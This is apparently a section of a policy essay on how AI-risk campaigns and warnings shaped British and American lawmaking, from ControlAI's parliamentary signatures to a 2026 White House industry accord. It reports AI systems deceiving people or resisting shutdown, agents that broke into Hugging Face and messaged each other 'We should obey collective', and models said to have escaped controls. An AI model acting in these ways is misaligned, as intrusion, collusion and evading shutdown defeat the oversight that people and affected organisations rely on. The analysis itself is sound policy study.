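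lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that 125 legislators had signed ControlAI's text, which contains the word "extinction", by 5 May 2026. Early readers in Parliament had told the group that nobody would sign a text with that word in it. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About half of the Westminster signatories were members of the House of Commons, or roughly 7% of its members.

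About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Members of the public sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website, but these brought in only an estimated five to ten signatures, or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. García Martínez thinks the emails also made the issue more prominent and meetings easier to arrange.

A signature costs a politician some reputation but commits nobody to a law, much like a vote for the 1983 freeze resolution in the US House of Representatives. Some signatories and their colleagues have gone further:

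- In January 2026, members of the House of Lords discussed superintelligence in two debates, one of them about an international moratorium.
- In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and colleagues from three parties proposed an amendment to a government bill on cybersecurity. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency.
- Sobel later introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law.

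Andrea says in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the group's work led to a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings, at which he and a colleague testified.

Almost all of these figures come from the campaign itself. lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and uses the comparison to argue for more funding. lgonza discloses a conflict of interest, as a member of a volunteer group that works with ControlAI. ControlAI recruited about 94 politicians a year, while Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, recruited about 45. But the People's Pledge, which demanded a referendum on membership of the European Union, recruited faster in the House of Commons. It signed up 87 members in about a year, while ControlAI signed up about 35 a year there.

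The Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, got much closer to changing policy. About 200,000 people wrote to their representatives after it began in 2005, 412 MPs signed a motion of support, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. It also had one simple demand, but more than a hundred organisations supported it and the public already accepted that climate change was a problem.

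The briefings can't show whether simple warnings persuade legislators better than technical ones. Politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who refuse, and no group of politicians received a risk assessment instead. Each meeting also combined both kinds of message. Politicians heard a one-sentence claim about extinction and then an explanation, including the fact that AI systems sometimes deceive people or resist shutdown without being programmed to. García Martínez recalls that these details surprised people.

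One politician interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The politician said they could go home fully aware of the danger and still not know what to do. Since then, she has raised practical steps earlier in such conversations. Her experience fits Witte's model of fear and efficacy, although she was not testing it.

She also names two outside influences, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. A third, the AI companies' access to ministers, works against the campaign. Ministers control most of what becomes law in Britain, and lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. The count shows that the campaign's success in Parliament was mostly among people who don't write government policy, but it doesn't prove that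 the companies got their way, because ministers have ordinary reasons to meet large employers.

### Risk registers and official assessments

Governments also produce their own technical assessments of danger. Britain's National Risk Register scores dozens of possible emergencies separately by likelihood and impact, and officials use the scores to decide what to plan for. Decisions can therefore be traced to an assessment, though they are not always good decisions. Pandemic influenza was near the top of the register for years, and officials planned for it. When a coronavirus arrived instead, the plans did not suit it well. The public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

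The register also covers no more than the next five years, which makes rare catastrophes seem less important. At the false-alarm model's median rate of 0.9% a year, the chance of a mistaken nuclear war is about 4% over five years but 24% over thirty.

In 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act with support from both parties. The Act told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of the catastrophic and existential risks of the next thirty years. According to Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, the Act defines existential risk as the potential for "an outcome that would result in human extinction". This definition is narrower than many researchers' because it leaves out a future in which people survive but permanently lose power to AI.

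Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) at RAND, an American research organisation, carried out the assessment for the government. They examined the dangers of AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The Act also requires agencies to plan how to reduce the risks and how to protect civilians if a catastrophe happens.

Congress passed the law before the assessment existed, so the assessment can't have caused it. A plan that an agency writes because the law requires it is weak evidence of the assessment's influence. Much better evidence would be a budget or procedure that officials changed after reading the assessment, and a document that cites the assessment as the reason.

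The Act is still unusual. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there’s a problem* presents it as a blueprint for other countries and argues that no government is yet making a systematic effort to understand these risks.

The influence of the *International AI Safety Report* is even harder to trace, because it does not recommend policies. This probably helped governments with opposing views to support the project, but it also left ministers with no policy advice to adopt. The first full edition came out shortly before an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Having a shared account of the evidence did not lead governments to agree on policy at the summit, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration.

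Technical work may have more effect through the people who do it. Bengio, who leads the report, also chaired one of the expert groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When developers of the most powerful models sign the code, they agree to assess four dangers separately: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The report also covers these dangers, but researchers had used similar categories for years, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the report shaped the code.

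The code illustrates why detailed accounts tend to reappear once officials start writing rules. A regulator can require a test of whether a model helps people make a pathogen, but it can't order a company to reduce its p(doom) from 10% to 5%, because nobody could check whether the company had done so.

### From an employees' letter to a White House accord

In the United States, warnings of nearly every type reached the government within a few months of 2026.

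| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | President Trump orders a voluntary scheme for officials to examine powerful AI models before release |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; employees of AI companies publish the letter *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders announces a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 16 September | Experts brief senators in private |
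| 23 September | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar present the bill in detail |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 4 October | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials |
| 3 December | Officials and companies agree dates for carrying out the accord |

In the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,000 employees warned of a real risk that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They gave no number, but they did give a cause, the use of AI to build better AI. According to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026), Senator Sanders quoted the letter when he announced his bill.

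Sanders gave the Hugging Face attack as another reason and posted lines the agents had written to one another, such as "We should obey collective." His office emphasised the incidents even more. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), the office argued that the bill was necessary because systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped controls or entered other organisations' computers without permission.

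Sanders then arranged a briefing for senators of both parties. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, lists the invited speakers as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, reports that only one Republican senator attended and that there is no transcript. Outsiders therefore can't compare what the speakers said with what the senators did next.

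The public heard a deadline when Hinton, asked how long legislators had to act, answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Like climate campaigners' "12 years," the deadline is easy to remember and will be easy to quote against him in late 2027. It also came at a bad time to pass new laws, since the House was leaving for the election campaign and AI legislation had stalled in the Senate.

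The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) describes other officials, at the Pentagon, who dismissed apocalyptic warnings as another round of panic about data centres. They did so a few days before the briefing, when the break-ins were already well known.

A simple demand such as "ban superintelligence" or "freeze nuclear weapons" needs more detail before it can become law. In their one-page summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define the banned systems in two ways. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

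The bill would leave questions such as when a model meets the first definition to a new federal department, advised by a board of AI experts. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president suggested that it might count as artificial general intelligence. Depending on the department's test, the ban could apply to a product already on sale or to nothing for years. The bill would also pause advanced development until the department had rules in place, and people who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

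Six days later the White House chose a very different approach. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a single page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describe its four layers of control:

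1. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and prevents them from gaining unintended access to computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor checks it independently.
4. A committee of independent board members reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

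The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of the year, and to aim for a first meeting of each board committee by 31 January 2027. If they meet those dates, outsiders will be able to check whether the committees exist, but may not be able to check whether the controls work.

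On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The White House chose the term to convey the technology's promise and potential, but campaigners had used nearly the same word for a technology that might kill everyone. A campaign that depends on one word is vulnerable to an opponent who can change its meaning. An American who hears that a senator wants to ban superintelligence may now think the senator wants to ban chatbots.

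### Separating the letter from the break-ins

The accord came about two months after the letter, but little in it suggests that the letter shaped it. The employees had asked the government to support international control over the pace of AI's self-improvement, and the accord includes neither a limit on pace nor an international commitment. Its promise to keep models out of systems they are not supposed to enter matches the Hugging Face attack much more closely than the employees' request.

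Even so, the attack can't explain everything. Trump had already ordered the voluntary scheme for examining new models in June, and Crowell & Moring attribute that order to the cybersecurity risks of the latest systems, so the administration was worried about hacking by AI before OpenAI's agents did any. Baker Botts present an investigation of AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, as part of the enforcement pressure that followed the summer's break-ins, but Axios reported in September that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

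Industry interests probably explain the accord's form better than its timing. Voluntary audits cost companies far less than a pause or a licensing system would, and companies can point to the signed accord when anyone demands a law. Sanders' bill may have made the accord more attractive to them by showing what a stricter government could do, though nobody involved is known to have said so. But not all the companies wanted less regulation. The Los Angeles Times notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk of SpaceX and xAI, had called for more government oversight than Trump would accept. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspects a different motive and has warned companies against using safety fears to get rules that keep out competitors.

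Voters may also have influenced politicians. An election was five weeks away, and Quinnipiac's September poll found overwhelming support for requiring companies to meet independent safety standards. The accord's use of outside auditors resembles that policy, but is voluntary. Several likely 2028 presidential candidates also hurried to publish AI plans in September. They could have been responding to the letter, the break-ins or the polls, and may not know which themselves.

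In Britain, Sobel and his colleagues proposed their emergency shutdown powers in March 2026, four months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have caused the proposal. ControlAI had briefed legislators and helped with the drafting, which makes its influence on the amendment much easier to believe than the letter's influence on the accord. After the attack, the campaign had a new example. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that she could not believe how far she had to scroll to find news of the attack.

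Technical findings were also used in the American talks, in this case to reassure people. At the December meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. Researchers who count new laws will miss the influence of an assessment that prevents an unnecessary emergency measure, although it affects policy just as much as one that prompts a law.
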